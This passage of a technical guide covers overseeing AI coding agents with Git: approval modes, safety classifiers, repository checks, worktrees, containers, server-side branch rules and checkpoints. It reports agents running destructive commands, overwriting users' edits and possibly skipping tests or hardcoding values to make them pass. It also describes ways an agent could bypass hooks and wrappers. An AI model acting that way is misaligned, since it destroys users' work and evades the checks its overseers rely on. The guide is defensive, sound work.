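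Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. A model graded the sessions, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more often for minor problems, auto mode would look safer even if it caused just as much serious harm.

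Human approval looks better in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, such as spending money and sending messages, and 7 of them went beyond what the user had asked. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some relied on a model's review and some wrote rules in advance.

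Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, and that automatic review blocked about 54%. That difference is well within the margin of error, but 60% is far above 13.6%. The tasks were different, and Yan's participants had only 18 decisions, each with a description of the action. The results suggest that people can catch more when the requests are few and understandable.

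### When a person should still approve

Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March, it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who already approved every action carefully.

The classifier's mistakes help explain why. It is often wrong about what the user agreed to, which only the user knows. People mostly fail through inattention, which matters less if they review only a few important decisions. High-stakes changes are also often the hardest to undo. Missing one dangerous command in ten may be tolerable when a commit can restore the files, but not when the command deletes a customer database.

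*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking about more actions can make oversight less safe. Someone who has approved 300 harmless requests may no longer be reading them and is likely to approve a harmful one too. Fewer prompts may make careful review possible, but they don't ensure it. In Yan's study, participants who wrote rules had about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked less overreach than the people who approved every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the rule-writing group, 133 had a person's explicit approval.

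Claude Code users can require manual approval for selected commands and leave the rest to auto mode. Anthropic explains that an "ask" rule for `git push` forces an approval prompt even in auto mode, and that a "deny" rule blocks the command in every mode. Telling the agent "don't push" is weaker, because the classifier rereads the conversation each time and the harness may have dropped that message to shorten the conversation.

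These rules match the command as written, so a rule for `git push` may not catch a script that pushes. Branch protection on the remote server still applies, because the server checks the push itself. The person approving a command also needs to check what it runs. In one case that Wu, Chen and colleagues describe, the user asked for a database migration and auto mode allowed `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. A person would have had to read the migration's code before approving the command to know that it would drop them.

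## What should be checked in a repository before the agent starts?

Before an agent starts, the user should put the repository in a clean state, with no uncommitted edits and no untracked files that matter. This takes a few minutes.

Starting with no uncommitted changes means the later diff shows only the agent's work. If the user leaves 40 half-finished, uncommitted lines in `config.ts` and the agent adds 10 more, the diff shows 50 changed lines, and the reviewer has to remember which ones the agent wrote.

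Committing the user's own work before the agent starts also makes it recoverable with ordinary Git commands. If the agent then runs `git reset --hard`, the user may lose some time but not the work.

`git status` leaves out ignored files by default, so a repository that looks clean can still be at risk. Ignored files often include local settings and passwords that exist nowhere else.

### Five files and eight commands

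The commands that discard work differ in which files they affect. Take a project with five files:

- `auth.ts` is committed and unchanged.
- `config.ts` is committed, but the user has edited it since and hasn't added the edit to the index.
- `session.ts` is new. The user has added it to the index but never committed it.
- `notes.md` is an untracked draft.
- `.env` is an ignored file that holds a database password.

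The table shows what each of eight commands does to each file when run from the project's top folder. "Stashed" means Git removes the work from the folder but keeps a copy the user can restore.

| Command | `auth.ts` | Edit to `config.ts` | `session.ts` | `notes.md` | `.env` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git restore .` | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| `git reset --hard` | Kept | Lost | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
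| `git clean -fd` | Kept | Kept | Kept | Deleted | Kept |
| `git clean -fdx` | Kept | Kept | Kept | Deleted | Deleted |
| `git stash` | Kept | Stashed | Stashed | Kept | Kept |
| `git stash -u` | Kept | Stashed | Stashed | Stashed | Kept |
| `git stash -a` | Kept | Stashed | Stashed | Stashed | Stashed |
| `rm -rf .git` | On disk only | On disk only | On disk only | Kept | Kept |

`session.ts` is the file most likely to surprise people, because `git restore .` keeps it and `git reset --hard` deletes it. `git restore .` copies files from the index, which contains `session.ts`, but any edits made after the user added the file are lost. `git reset --hard` makes the folder match the last commit, which doesn't contain `session.ts`. The deleted file's contents remain in Git's database for a while, without a file name. The database has no copy of the edit to `config.ts`, because the user never added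 it.

`git reset --hard` normally leaves untracked files alone, although some guides to Git claim it deletes them. It does replace an untracked file if Git needs to write a tracked file at the same path. For example, a user may have an untracked draft called `notes.md` in a project that once tracked a file with that name. If an agent resets to a commit that contains the old `notes.md`, Git writes that version over the user's draft.

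The claim may be popular because people often run `git reset --hard` and `git clean -fd` together, which does remove untracked files. If `-x` is added to `git clean`, only `auth.ts` and the committed version of `config.ts` remain from the example. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that mild requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run `git clean -xfd`, `git reset --hard` or a force push.

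Unlike the other commands, deleting `.git` leaves all five files as they are, including the unfinished edit. But it destroys the history, the index, the reflog and every stash, so the user loses all earlier versions of `config.ts`.

### The check, in order

The order of these checks matters because a commit in the wrong repository does not protect the code the agent will change, and a test result is useful only if the user knows which version was tested.

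1. Confirm the repository and the branch. `git rev-parse --show-toplevel` prints the repository's top folder, and `git branch --show-current` prints the branch. The folder isn't always the expected one. Some people keep their whole home directory in Git to track their settings, and if a project inside it has no repository of its own, Git commands run in the project act on the larger repository. A `git reset --hard` would then discard unsaved changes to settings files all over the home directory.

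2. Read the status, including ignored files. For the example, `git status --short --ignored` prints:

   ```
    M config.ts
   A  session.ts
   ?? notes.md
   !! .env
   ```

`auth.ts` doesn't appear because it matches the last commit. Git shows an untracked or ignored folder as a single line, which can hide a draft among build output. Adding `-uall` lists the files one by one, though a folder of installed libraries may produce thousands of lines. `git clean -ndx` is a useful second check because it lists what `git clean -fdx` would delete, without deleting anything.

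3. Commit or copy unfinished work. In the example, the user creates a temporary branch, adds `config.ts`, `session.ts` and `notes.md` by name, and commits them. `.env` shouldn't go into Git, so the user copies it to a password manager or a folder outside the project. After this step, `.env` is the only one of the five files whose contents the Git commands in the table can destroy, and a copy of it exists.

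4. Record the starting commit. `git rev-parse HEAD` prints its identifier. If the agent commits as it works, a plain `git diff` at the end may show nothing at all, because it leaves out changes that are already in a commit. `git diff` followed by the starting identifier covers everything the agent did to tracked files, in however many commits. It doesn't show new files that nobody has added, so the user still needs `git status` for those. A tag or branch can mark the starting point too, but an agent that can run Git can move or delete it. The user should also write the identifier down somewhere else.

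5. Run the tests and save the result. If three tests fail before the agent starts, the user can't blame the agent for those three, and the agent has no reason to "fix" code outside its task. Running the suite twice helps to find tests that pass or fail at random. Tests can also write files, so the user should run `git status` again afterwards and deal with anything new.

6. Push or back up to a place where the agent can't write. A push protects the history against the loss of `.git`, but it sends only commits, not stashes, uncommitted edits or ignored files. It also protects less if the agent can use the same credentials to force-push over the branch or delete it. Branch protection on the server can prevent this. Without a suitable server, `git bundle create` packs branches and their history into one file, which the user can put on a drive and then disconnect.

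Whether a copy in a neighbouring folder is safe from the agent depends on the agent's permissions. According to OpenAI, when Codex runs on the user's machine, its default sandbox limits edits to the current workspace, so sandboxed commands can't change a copy outside the workspace. But if a command fails in the sandbox, the user can approve running it with full access, and it could then change the copy.

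All six steps may feel excessive for a small change to one file. The third and fourth are the most worth keeping, because they take seconds and can't be done after work is lost.

### A work-in-progress commit or a stash

Developers often use `git stash` to clear away unfinished work. Before an agent starts, a work-in-progress commit on a temporary branch is usually safer.

The main problem with the stash is that the agent can use it too. All stashes in a repository sit in one list, and `git stash pop` takes the newest, whoever made it. Suppose the user stashes the edit to `config.ts` and starts the agent. To check whether a test failed before its own changes, the agent runs `git stash`, then the test, then `git stash pop`. If the agent hasn't changed anything yet, `git stash` creates no entry, so `git stash pop` restores the user's edit and removes it from the list. The edit is now an uncommitted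 change in the agent's working tree, which the user was trying to avoid. `git stash clear` is worse because it deletes the whole list, and recovering the entries means searching Git's database for commits that nothing points to.

Restoring a stash can also be awkward. If the agent has changed the same lines of `config.ts` as the stash, the user has to resolve a conflict. If the user stashed `notes.md` with `-u` and the agent has since created its own `notes.md`, Git won't overwrite the new file. Git keeps the stash in both cases, so the user's work isn't lost.

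When unfinished work is committed to a temporary branch, the commit has a name, an author and a place in the history. The reflog records it, and the user can push it. If the agent's task depends on the unfinished work, the agent can start from the temporary branch. If the unfinished work breaks the tests, the user can switch back to `main`, where the tests pass, and start the agent there. To resume the work later, the user returns to the temporary branch and runs `git reset HEAD~1`, which removes the commit but leaves its contents on disk as uncommitted edits.

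A commit of everything may include secrets, because `git add -A` adds every untracked file that no ignore rule covers. In the example, `.env` is safe, but a file called `.env.local` might not match the rule, and `notes.md` might contain an access key that the user pasted in while debugging. Ignore rules also have no effect on files that Git already tracks. `git check-ignore -v .env` shows which rule, if any, covers `.env`.

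Deleting a key in a later commit doesn't remove it from the earlier one. Before a push, the user can rewrite the commit, although the old version stays in the local database until Git removes it. After a push, anyone who has fetched the branch may have the key, so the user has to revoke it. It's therefore better to add files by name and to read `git diff --cached`, which shows exactly what the commit will contain.

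Some projects run automatic checks before each commit, and half-finished code may fail them. `git commit --no-verify` skips these checks, including any that scan for secrets. Stashing the work instead can also store secrets in Git. `git stash -a` copies `.env` into Git's database, although an ordinary push doesn't upload that copy.

### How well models preserve a user's edits

A dirty working tree may also make an agent more dangerous. OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during a run. A plausible reason is that the agent treats unexpected changes to a file as errors and tries to undo them.

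OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a second model that played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent earned a reward if it didn't revert those edits. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program for the model to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on LessWrong, welcomes the rise from 0.66 to 0.76.

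Avoiding damage is easier than undoing one's own work in a folder that also contains someone else's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training for this harder skill, in which the model has to revert its own changes after a long run and leave simulated user work intact. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for four models:

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Reverts its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work while reverting |
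|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The training that raised GPT-5.3-Codex's avoidance score didn't carry over to reverting, where the model did worse than its predecessor on both measures. GPT-5.5 did far better but still reverted perfectly only about half the time. These were deliberately hard cases with long runs, so the scores don't measure how often an ordinary "undo that" will go wrong. They suggest, though, that the user shouldn't rely on the agent to separate its own edits from the user's. A clean start and a recorded commit make that separation unnecessary, because Git can return the tracked files to the starting point with one command.

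When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking on internal coding sessions, GPT-5.5 also acted more often as though existing work was its own. Nearly all of the extra misbehaviour in that comparison was low severity, but an agent that mistakes the user's draft for its own may be more likely to discard it.

The next model family didn't continue the rise in avoidance. In July 2026, OpenAI published these scores for GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models:

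| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 scores 0.90 in one card and 0.88 in the other. OpenAI explains that it compares against recent snapshots of older models, so their scores can shift slightly. OpenAI also tested and released earlier models with extra prompts that urged caution, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting work without needing those prompts. Some of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Sol may come from this difference. The scores from all the cards shouldn't be joined into one trend line, but small differences in score don't change the practical conclusion that every model in the table sometimes overwrote work it should have left alone.

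OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports encouraging results from a different test, in which models used workplace software such as email and project management tools. Without instructions about when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. With those instructions, which users get by default, neither model took one. The test didn't involve uncommitted code, so the 0.0% can't be compared with the 0.83.

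Starting with a clean repository can't prevent edits from appearing while the agent is working, which was the problem in OpenAI's original finding. The user should stop editing in the agent's folder until it finishes, or give the agent a separate working tree.

### Written instructions and Git hooks

Advice to developers often includes two substitutes for this preparation. One is to write "never run `git reset --hard`" in the instruction file the agent reads at the start of a session. The other is to install a "pre-reset" hook that makes Git refuse the command.

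Written instructions probably help, since OpenAI relied partly on extra prompting to keep its earlier models from overwriting users' edits. But GPT-5.5 still fell short of a perfect score, and Zhong and colleagues found dozens of reports in which an agent ignored an instruction or lost it when the harness shortened the session. Instructions also name particular commands, so an agent that obeys "never run `git reset --hard`" can still discard the same edit with `git checkout -- config.ts` or by overwriting the file.

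A Git hook is a script that Git runs at a fixed point in certain operations, such as before a commit, rebase or push. Git's manual lists no hook that runs before `git reset`, `git restore`, `git clean` or `git stash`. If a user saves a script as `pre-reset` in the hooks folder, Git never runs it and gives no warning, so the user may wrongly believe that the repository has a safeguard.

The `post-checkout` and `reference-transaction` hooks run too late to protect uncommitted edits. `post-checkout` runs after Git has replaced the files. `reference-transaction` can stop Git from moving a branch, but `git reset --hard` overwrites the files before updating the branch, so the edits are already gone by the time the hook can block the update. `git clean` doesn't move a branch, so that hook can't stop it. Git aliases can't block these commands either, because Git ignores an alias with the same name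 as a built-in command. By default, `git clean` won't run without `-f`, but an agent can add the flag.

Hooks are more useful for other parts of the check. A `pre-commit` hook can scan for secrets, and a `pre-push` hook can block a force push. An agent can bypass both with `--no-verify`, or edit them, since they're ordinary files, usually in `.git/hooks`. Git also doesn't copy them when someone clones the repository. A server hook such as `pre-receive` is stronger because the agent's machine doesn't control it, but it runs only when someone pushes, so it can't protect a draft that exists only on the user's disk.

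A check that runs before `git reset --hard` therefore has to sit outside Git. One option is a wrapper named `git` that inspects each command before passing it to the real program, though an agent can bypass it by calling the real program by its full path. The harness is a better place for the check. According to Anthropic's changelog, as quoted in Context Studios' company blog post *Claude Code 2.1.183*, auto mode blocks destructive Git commands "unless discard is explicitly requested". To apply that exception, the classifier must judge what the user meant, and Anthropic found that most of the mistakes it examined came from this kind of judgment. A user who says "throw away your changes and start again" has arguably asked for a discard. If the working tree was clean at the start and nobody else has changed it, the command can discard only the agent's changes.

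## Should the agent work on a branch, in a worktree or in a separate copy?

For most supervised tasks on the user's own machine, a linked worktree is the best place for an agent's edits. It is a second folder attached to the same repository, so the agent can edit files there or run `git reset --hard` without changing the files in the user's folder. A new branch in the same folder is enough only if the repository is clean and the user leaves the folder alone until the agent finishes. An agent that works unattended or without approval prompts should run in a container or on a cloud machine, because a worktree doesn't restrict the agent's access to the rest of the disk.

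A separate clone is a full copy of the repository with its own `.git`. A container is an isolated environment on the user's machine with its own filesystem. The table shows what the agent shares with the user in each place. Its last column assumes that the container or cloud machine has its own clone.

| | New branch | Linked worktree | Separate clone | Container or cloud machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
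| Project files | Shared | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Index and current branch | Shared | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Other branches and stashes | Shared | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Hooks and repository configuration | Shared | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Login credentials | Shared | Shared | Shared | Only what the user or provider supplies |
| Ports and database servers | Shared | Shared | Shared | Usually separate |
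| Rest of the user's disk | Shared | Shared | Shared | Only folders the user connects |

### Why a branch doesn't protect uncommitted work

A branch can't protect an edit that isn't in a commit. Suppose the user is on `main` with an uncommitted edit to `config.ts`:

1. The user runs `git switch -c agent/fix-auth`. Git creates a second name for the commit that `main` points to and leaves the files alone, so the edit to `config.ts` is still on disk and still in no commit.
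2. The agent edits `auth.ts`, the tests fail, and it runs `git reset --hard`. Both edits disappear.
3. The user switches back to `main`. Its commit hasn't changed, but it never contained the edit to `config.ts`.

If the agent committed everything in step 2 instead of resetting, its commit would include the user's edit. Rejecting the branch would then remove that edit from the user's files along with the agent's work.

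Vaughan's *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* recommends a throwaway branch and claims that it gives "complete isolation with zero risk to your main branch". The user creates a branch, runs Codex, reviews `git diff main...HEAD`, and then either merges the branch or switches to `main` and deletes the branch.

The recipe has no step that commits the agent's work. If the agent doesn't commit either, both branches still point to the same commit, so there is nothing to merge, and `git diff main...HEAD` prints nothing because it compares only commits. If the user rejects the work, switching to `main` carries the uncommitted edits along, and deleting the branch removes only its name, so the rejected changes remain in the user's files. Elsewhere in the article, Vaughan advises committing before and after each session, which would fix this.

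Commits on a throwaway branch don't move `main` as long as the agent stays on that branch, but some risk remains. The agent can switch to `main` itself, and its edits land in the folder from which the user runs the program. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* warns that branches alone don't isolate edits in a shared folder.

### What a linked worktree separates

According to the worktree manual from Git (2025), each linked worktree has its own index and `HEAD`, the record of what the folder has checked out, but shares almost everything else in the repository. Running `git reset --hard` or `git clean -fd` in the agent's folder therefore leaves the user's uncommitted edits alone.

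Git also allows only one worktree to check out a given branch, unless the user forces it. OpenAI's *Worktrees*, part of the Codex documentation, explains that moving the same branch from two folders could lose commits. The Codex app avoids this by starting each worktree at a commit with no branch checked out, a state called a detached `HEAD`. The user can create a branch there later.

The agent can still cause harm through the shared parts. From its own folder, it can restore or delete the user's stashes and delete any branch that no worktree has checked out. Hooks and configuration also come from the main repository, according to Git's page on repository layout. If the agent changes the `pre-commit` hook, the changed script runs with the user's permissions the next time the user commits.

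A worktree is also an ordinary folder, so commands run in it can still change files outside it. For example, `rm -rf "$HOME"` would still delete the user's home directory.

Claude Code adds four checks of its own for sessions in a worktree. Anthropic lists them as blocks on:

- edits to files in the user's main folder through the built-in tools;
- commands that run from the main folder, or whose starting folder Claude Code can't verify;
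- commands that point Git at the main folder;
- commands whose text doesn't show whether any Git command in them would stay inside the worktree.

None of the checks tracks which files a shell command writes, so a `cp` can overwrite a file in the main folder unless a permission rule or the sandbox stops it. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command in a worktree session, Claude Code normally saves that permission for the whole repository, and it remains after the worktree is removed.

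### One task in a worktree

Suppose the user has made the checks described in the previous section, and the recorded starting commit is `4f2a9c1`.

1. **Create the worktree.** `git worktree add -b agent/fix-auth ../project-agent 4f2a9c1` creates a folder next to the project, with a new branch that starts at the recorded commit. The folder contains none of the user's uncommitted edits. If Claude Code creates the worktree instead, it normally starts from the default branch on the remote, which may lack commits the user hasn't pushed. Setting `worktree.baseRef` to `head` makes it start from the user's current commit.

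2. **Supply what Git doesn't track.** The new folder has no `.env` and no installed libraries. The user can copy the first and reinstall the second. Claude Code copies ignored files that match a list in `.worktreeinclude`, and OpenAI's *Local environments* describes setup scripts that the Codex app runs in each new worktree. A straight copy of `.env` also gives the agent the same database as the user, so a version with a test database and a different port is safer.

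3. **Run the tests before the agent starts.** They passed in the user's folder at this commit, so a failure here probably means that something is missing from the new one.

4. **Start the agent in `../project-agent`.** The user asks it to commit after each piece of work that passes its tests. The first commit might fix `auth.ts` and the second add a test for it. If the third goes wrong, the user can return to the second.

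5. **Compare the result with the start.** `git diff 4f2a9c1 agent/fix-auth` shows everything the agent committed, and `git status` in its folder shows anything it left uncommitted. Comparing with `main` can mislead if `main` has moved since. `git diff main agent/fix-auth` would then show other people's new work in reverse, as if the agent had removed it. With three dots, `git diff main...agent/fix-auth` compares the branch with the point where it left `main`. What to look for in the diff is the subject of a later section.

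6. **Merge or reject the branch.** To accept the work, the user runs `git merge agent/fix-auth` on `main` in the original folder. In either case, `git worktree remove ../project-agent` then deletes the agent's folder. The branch has to go last, because Git won't delete a branch that a worktree has checked out. `git branch -d agent/fix-auth` deletes a merged branch, and `-D` deletes one with unmerged commits.

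Git won't remove a worktree that has uncommitted work, but this protection doesn't cover ignored files. Removing the worktree deletes them without warning, including any log or local database that the agent created.

A rejected branch is also harder to recover if the agent worked in a linked worktree rather than in the user's own folder. In the user's folder, the reflog for `HEAD` still lists the agent's commits after the branch is deleted. A linked worktree has its own reflog for `HEAD`, which Git deletes with the worktree, and deleting the branch deletes the branch's reflog. The user then has to search for the commits with `git fsck`. `git branch -D` prints the identifier of the branch's last commit, which the user should save if they might want the work back.

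### When to use a clone, a container or a cloud machine

A clone on the same machine protects the branches, stashes and hooks that a worktree shares. But `git clone ~/project ~/project-agent` makes the user's repository the clone's default remote, `origin`, so by default the agent can overwrite branches there with a force-push or delete them, except for the one the user has checked out. Running `git remote remove origin` in the clone prevents routine pushes of this kind. The user can then collect the agent's work by running `git fetch ../project-agent agent/fix-auth` in the original folder. The agent still runs under the user's account, so the clone doesn't protect the user's credentials or other files.

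How well a container protects the project depends on which folders the user connects to it. Docker offers several arrangements for its agent sandboxes. If the sandbox uses the project folder directly, the agent's edits appear there at once, as they would on a branch. If it gets only a linked worktree, the agent can edit files but can't use Git, because the worktree's `.git` points to a folder outside the sandbox. The user then makes the commits.

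In Docker's clone mode, the agent works in its own clone and can read the original repository but not change it. The user fetches the agent's branch and compares it with `main`. Removing the sandbox deletes the clone, so the user has to fetch or push anything worth keeping first. Docker's sandboxes also forward the user's SSH agent by default, if one is running, so that the coding agent can sign commits. An SSH agent is a program that holds login keys, and anything that can reach it can generally log in with those keys, so a coding agent in a container may still be able to use the user's credentials.

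A cloud machine goes further by keeping the agent off the user's computer. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) explains that the first version of its cloud agent ran this way because an agent on a local computer could accidentally destroy data, and one with network access could destroy a remote database. Codex cloud still works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, it checks out the chosen branch or commit in a container, runs the user's setup script, removes the secrets that the script used and then starts the agent, by default without internet access. Ordinary environment variables stay available throughout, so the agent can see a database password stored as one.

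Cloud agents usually start from the remote copy, which may be behind the user's local copy. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, a cloud session normally clones the current branch from GitHub. If that branch isn't on GitHub, the session starts from an earlier pushed commit or from the default branch. The agent never receives the user's unpushed work, so it can't damage that work, but it may fix a bug the user has already fixed.

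### Why parallel agents need one working tree each

Agents working in the same folder overwrite each other's edits and commit each other's unfinished work. They also compete for installed libraries, build output and lockfiles, the files that record exact library versions, according to *Git Workflow with Code Agents*. Giving each agent its own worktree solves these problems. Separate branches in one folder don't help, because a folder can have only one branch checked out at a time.

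Worktrees on one machine still share its ports, the numbered addresses on which local programs accept connections. If agents A and B both start the product on port 3000, B's server fails to start because A's is already using the port. B's tests then connect to A's server and may pass even though B's code is broken. Tests can also give wrong results if the agents share a test database and one agent's tests delete rows that the other's need. Each agent needs its own port and database, or its own container.

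Merging can still produce conflicts. If both agents changed the same lines of `config.ts`, Git pauses the second merge until the conflict is resolved. Willison considers agents good at resolving such conflicts and recommends having them make sure the automated tests pass before they complete the merge.

Conflicts that Git can't detect are more dangerous. Suppose A renames the function `getUser` to `findUser` and updates every call to it, while B adds a new file that calls `getUser`. Both branches pass their tests, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict because they changed different lines. The merged program fails because B's file calls a function that no longer exists.

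To catch this, the user can merge one branch at a time and test the combined code after each merge. *Git Workflow with Code Agents* recommends rebasing a branch before merging it, which means rewriting its commits to start from the latest `main`. The tests then run on the code that will end up in `main`. In the example, B's tests would fail after the rebase if any of them used the new file. Rebasing replaces the old commits, so it isn't safe on a branch that another agent is using.

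Hosted agents may not detect when another merge causes a conflict with their branch. Claude Code can watch a pull request and respond to failed tests and comments, but GitHub sends no notification when a change to `main` creates a conflict, so the user has to ask Claude Code to rebase.

### Limits that the server enforces

An agent with the user's permissions might bypass any of these local arrangements, but rules on the remote server still apply to whatever it pushes.

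On GitHub, the basic tool is a protected branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a protection rule blocks force pushes to the branch and its deletion by default. An ordinary push to `main` still succeeds, so a team that wants review has to make the rule require a pull request. The rule can also require approvals and passing tests. *Managing protected branches* notes that the free plans offer protected branches only for public repositories.

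By default, the rules don't apply to the repository's administrators. A developer working alone is usually the administrator, so an agent that pushes with that developer's token can ignore the rules. Applying the rules to administrators helps only partly, because a token with administrative rights may be able to change them. It's safer to give the agent its own account with write permission but no administrative rights.

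Giving an agent its own account can weaken required reviews. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but if the agent opens the pull request, the person who requested the work could count as an independent reviewer. The agent could also push more commits after the approval, unless the review rule cancels approvals when the branch changes.

A GitHub token can limit an agent to certain repositories and types of action, but it can't by itself limit the agent to one branch. To restrict branches, an organisation can add a rule that blocks changes to every branch whose name doesn't start with `agent/` and exempts its human developers. It can also keep the token away from the agent and have a separate service push the changes.

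According to GitHub, Copilot cloud agent, its hosted coding agent, can't run `git push` directly and can push to only one branch. This is either a new branch with a name starting with `copilot/` or the branch of an existing pull request where someone asked for its help. The agent can't approve or merge a pull request, and the person who asked for the work can't approve it either. Automated jobs also wait by default until someone with write access lets them run. This matters because a push to any branch can start a job that has access to the project's secrets.

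Claude Code's cloud sessions have looser limits. The user's GitHub token stays outside the machine where the agent runs, and a proxy adds it to each request. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* says the proxy rejects branch deletions and tag pushes but doesn't limit which branches the agent can update. The agent can therefore push to `main` if it is unprotected, and Anthropic tells users to set up GitHub's own rules to prevent this.

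In Codex cloud, the agent produces a diff, and the user decides whether to open a pull request from it. Mistral's hosted agent acts through the user's own access. *GitHub repositories and permissions* says the agent pushes with a token limited by both the user's permissions and those of Mistral's GitHub app, so a branch rule restricts the agent only if it also restricts the user.

### What isolation costs

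Setup can take longer than the task. In *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that cloud tasks took 15 minutes to change a few lines, mostly because each task reinstalled the programming language and rebuilt a table for code analysis. Codex keeps a prepared container for up to 12 hours to reduce setup time, but the user found the delays continued even with caching.

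Worktrees share the repository's history, but each needs its own copy of the project files, installed libraries and build output. If these take up 2 GB, ten worktrees need 20 GB. The Codex app keeps its 15 most recent worktrees by default and saves a snapshot of each older one before deleting it. Claude Code periodically removes old worktrees that it made for subagents and background sessions. It keeps any with uncommitted changes or unpushed commits, so abandoned experiments can stay on disk until someone deletes them.

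Old branches also become harder to merge as `main` changes. `git worktree list` shows which folders remain, and `git branch --no-merged main` lists the branches with commits that `main` lacks. A squash merge, which combines a branch's changes into one new commit, leaves the original branch on that list even though its changes are in `main`.

Missing local configuration is perhaps the most troublesome drawback, because an agent can mistake it for a bug. Suppose `.env` is absent and the login tests fail because the program has no database address. An agent told to make the tests pass may write an address into the code or skip the tests, and either change could reach `main` if the reviewer doesn't know why it's there. PostHog, which makes a tool for running coding agents, warns that worktrees can behave unexpectedly in complex development environments and recommends its cloud tasks for parallel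 agents. A cloud machine also starts without `.env`, so the user has to supply the configuration there.

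## What do automatic checkpoints save, and what do they miss?

Automatic checkpoints usually save the project files that an agent changes through its own editing tool. Some also save files changed by shell commands. Most leave out ignored files, and few can restore anything outside the project folder.

A checkpoint is a snapshot of files that the harness takes during a session so the user can return to it later. It can preserve versions between commits, which branches and worktrees don't.

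### Where tools keep the earlier versions

The simplest design is an edit log, in which the harness copies a file's old contents before its own editing tool changes them. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building programs on top of Claude Code, does this for its Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools. Each user prompt that starts a turn marks a restore point. When the user rewinds to one, the SDK restores the files the agent modified and deletes the ones it created.

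*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a similar log in OpenDev, an open-source agent. Each entry records a file's path, the type of change and the file's earlier contents. The undo command reverses the latest entry. The log keeps only the 50 most recent operations.

An edit log misses changes made outside the logged edits. Bui's example is `npm install`, which installs libraries and can rewrite the project's lockfile, `package-lock.json`. OpenDev therefore also keeps a shadow repository, a second Git repository stored outside the project that uses the project folder as its working tree. At each step that modifies files, OpenDev runs `git add .` and `git write-tree` against the shadow repository. These commands store the folder's current contents under an identifier. To undo a step, OpenDev compares the folder with the stored version and restores the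 files that differ. The user's Git history doesn't change, because the commands write to the shadow repository.

Cline, an agent that works inside a code editor, also uses a shadow repository. Cline's *Checkpoints* says that Cline commits the project's files there after every tool use, including shell commands. If the agent edits three files in a row, the user gets three checkpoints.

A third design puts the checkpoints in the user's own repository, under names that everyday Git commands don't list. Conductor, a Mac app for running several coding agents, works this way.

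### How Conductor takes a checkpoint

Conductor's developers wanted each checkpoint to be able to restore the current commit, the index and every uncommitted file, and they wanted to take the snapshot without disturbing any of these. Conductor's *How we built checkpointing* explains why they rejected simpler methods. An ordinary commit at each checkpoint would clutter the user's history. `git stash create` leaves out untracked files. `git stash -u` followed by `git stash apply` includes them, but it briefly removes the user's changes from the folder on every turn.

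The method they chose has five steps. In the earlier example project, `auth.ts` is unchanged, `config.ts` has an edit that isn't in the index, `session.ts` is new and in the index, `notes.md` is untracked and `.env` is ignored.

1. **Record the current commit.** Conductor saves the identifier of the commit that the user has checked out.
2. **Turn the index into a tree object.** A tree object is Git's stored record of a folder, with each file's name and a link to its contents. `git write-tree` makes one from the index. In the example, it holds `auth.ts`, the old `config.ts` and `session.ts`.
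3. **Turn the working tree into another tree object.** `git write-tree` can read only an index, so Conductor sets the variable `GIT_INDEX_FILE` to a temporary file and builds a second index there from the files on disk. The resulting tree also holds `notes.md` and the edited `config.ts`.
4. **Bundle the results in a commit.** Conductor creates a commit whose message contains all three identifiers.
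5. **Keep the commit under a private reference.** A reference is a name that points to something in Git's database. Branches are references under `refs/heads/`, and Conductor puts its own under `refs/conductor-checkpoints/`.

The user's branches stay where they were because Git's lower-level commands can create a commit without moving a branch, whereas `git commit` does both. The user's index stays the same because Conductor writes to a temporary index, and Conductor only reads the files on disk.

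The private reference also protects the checkpoint from Git's garbage collection, which deletes objects that nothing refers to. Git's manual says garbage collection tries hard to keep anything referenced under `refs/`. But it follows a commit's links to its tree and parents and ignores identifiers in the commit message, so the reference protects a tree only if the commit links to it.

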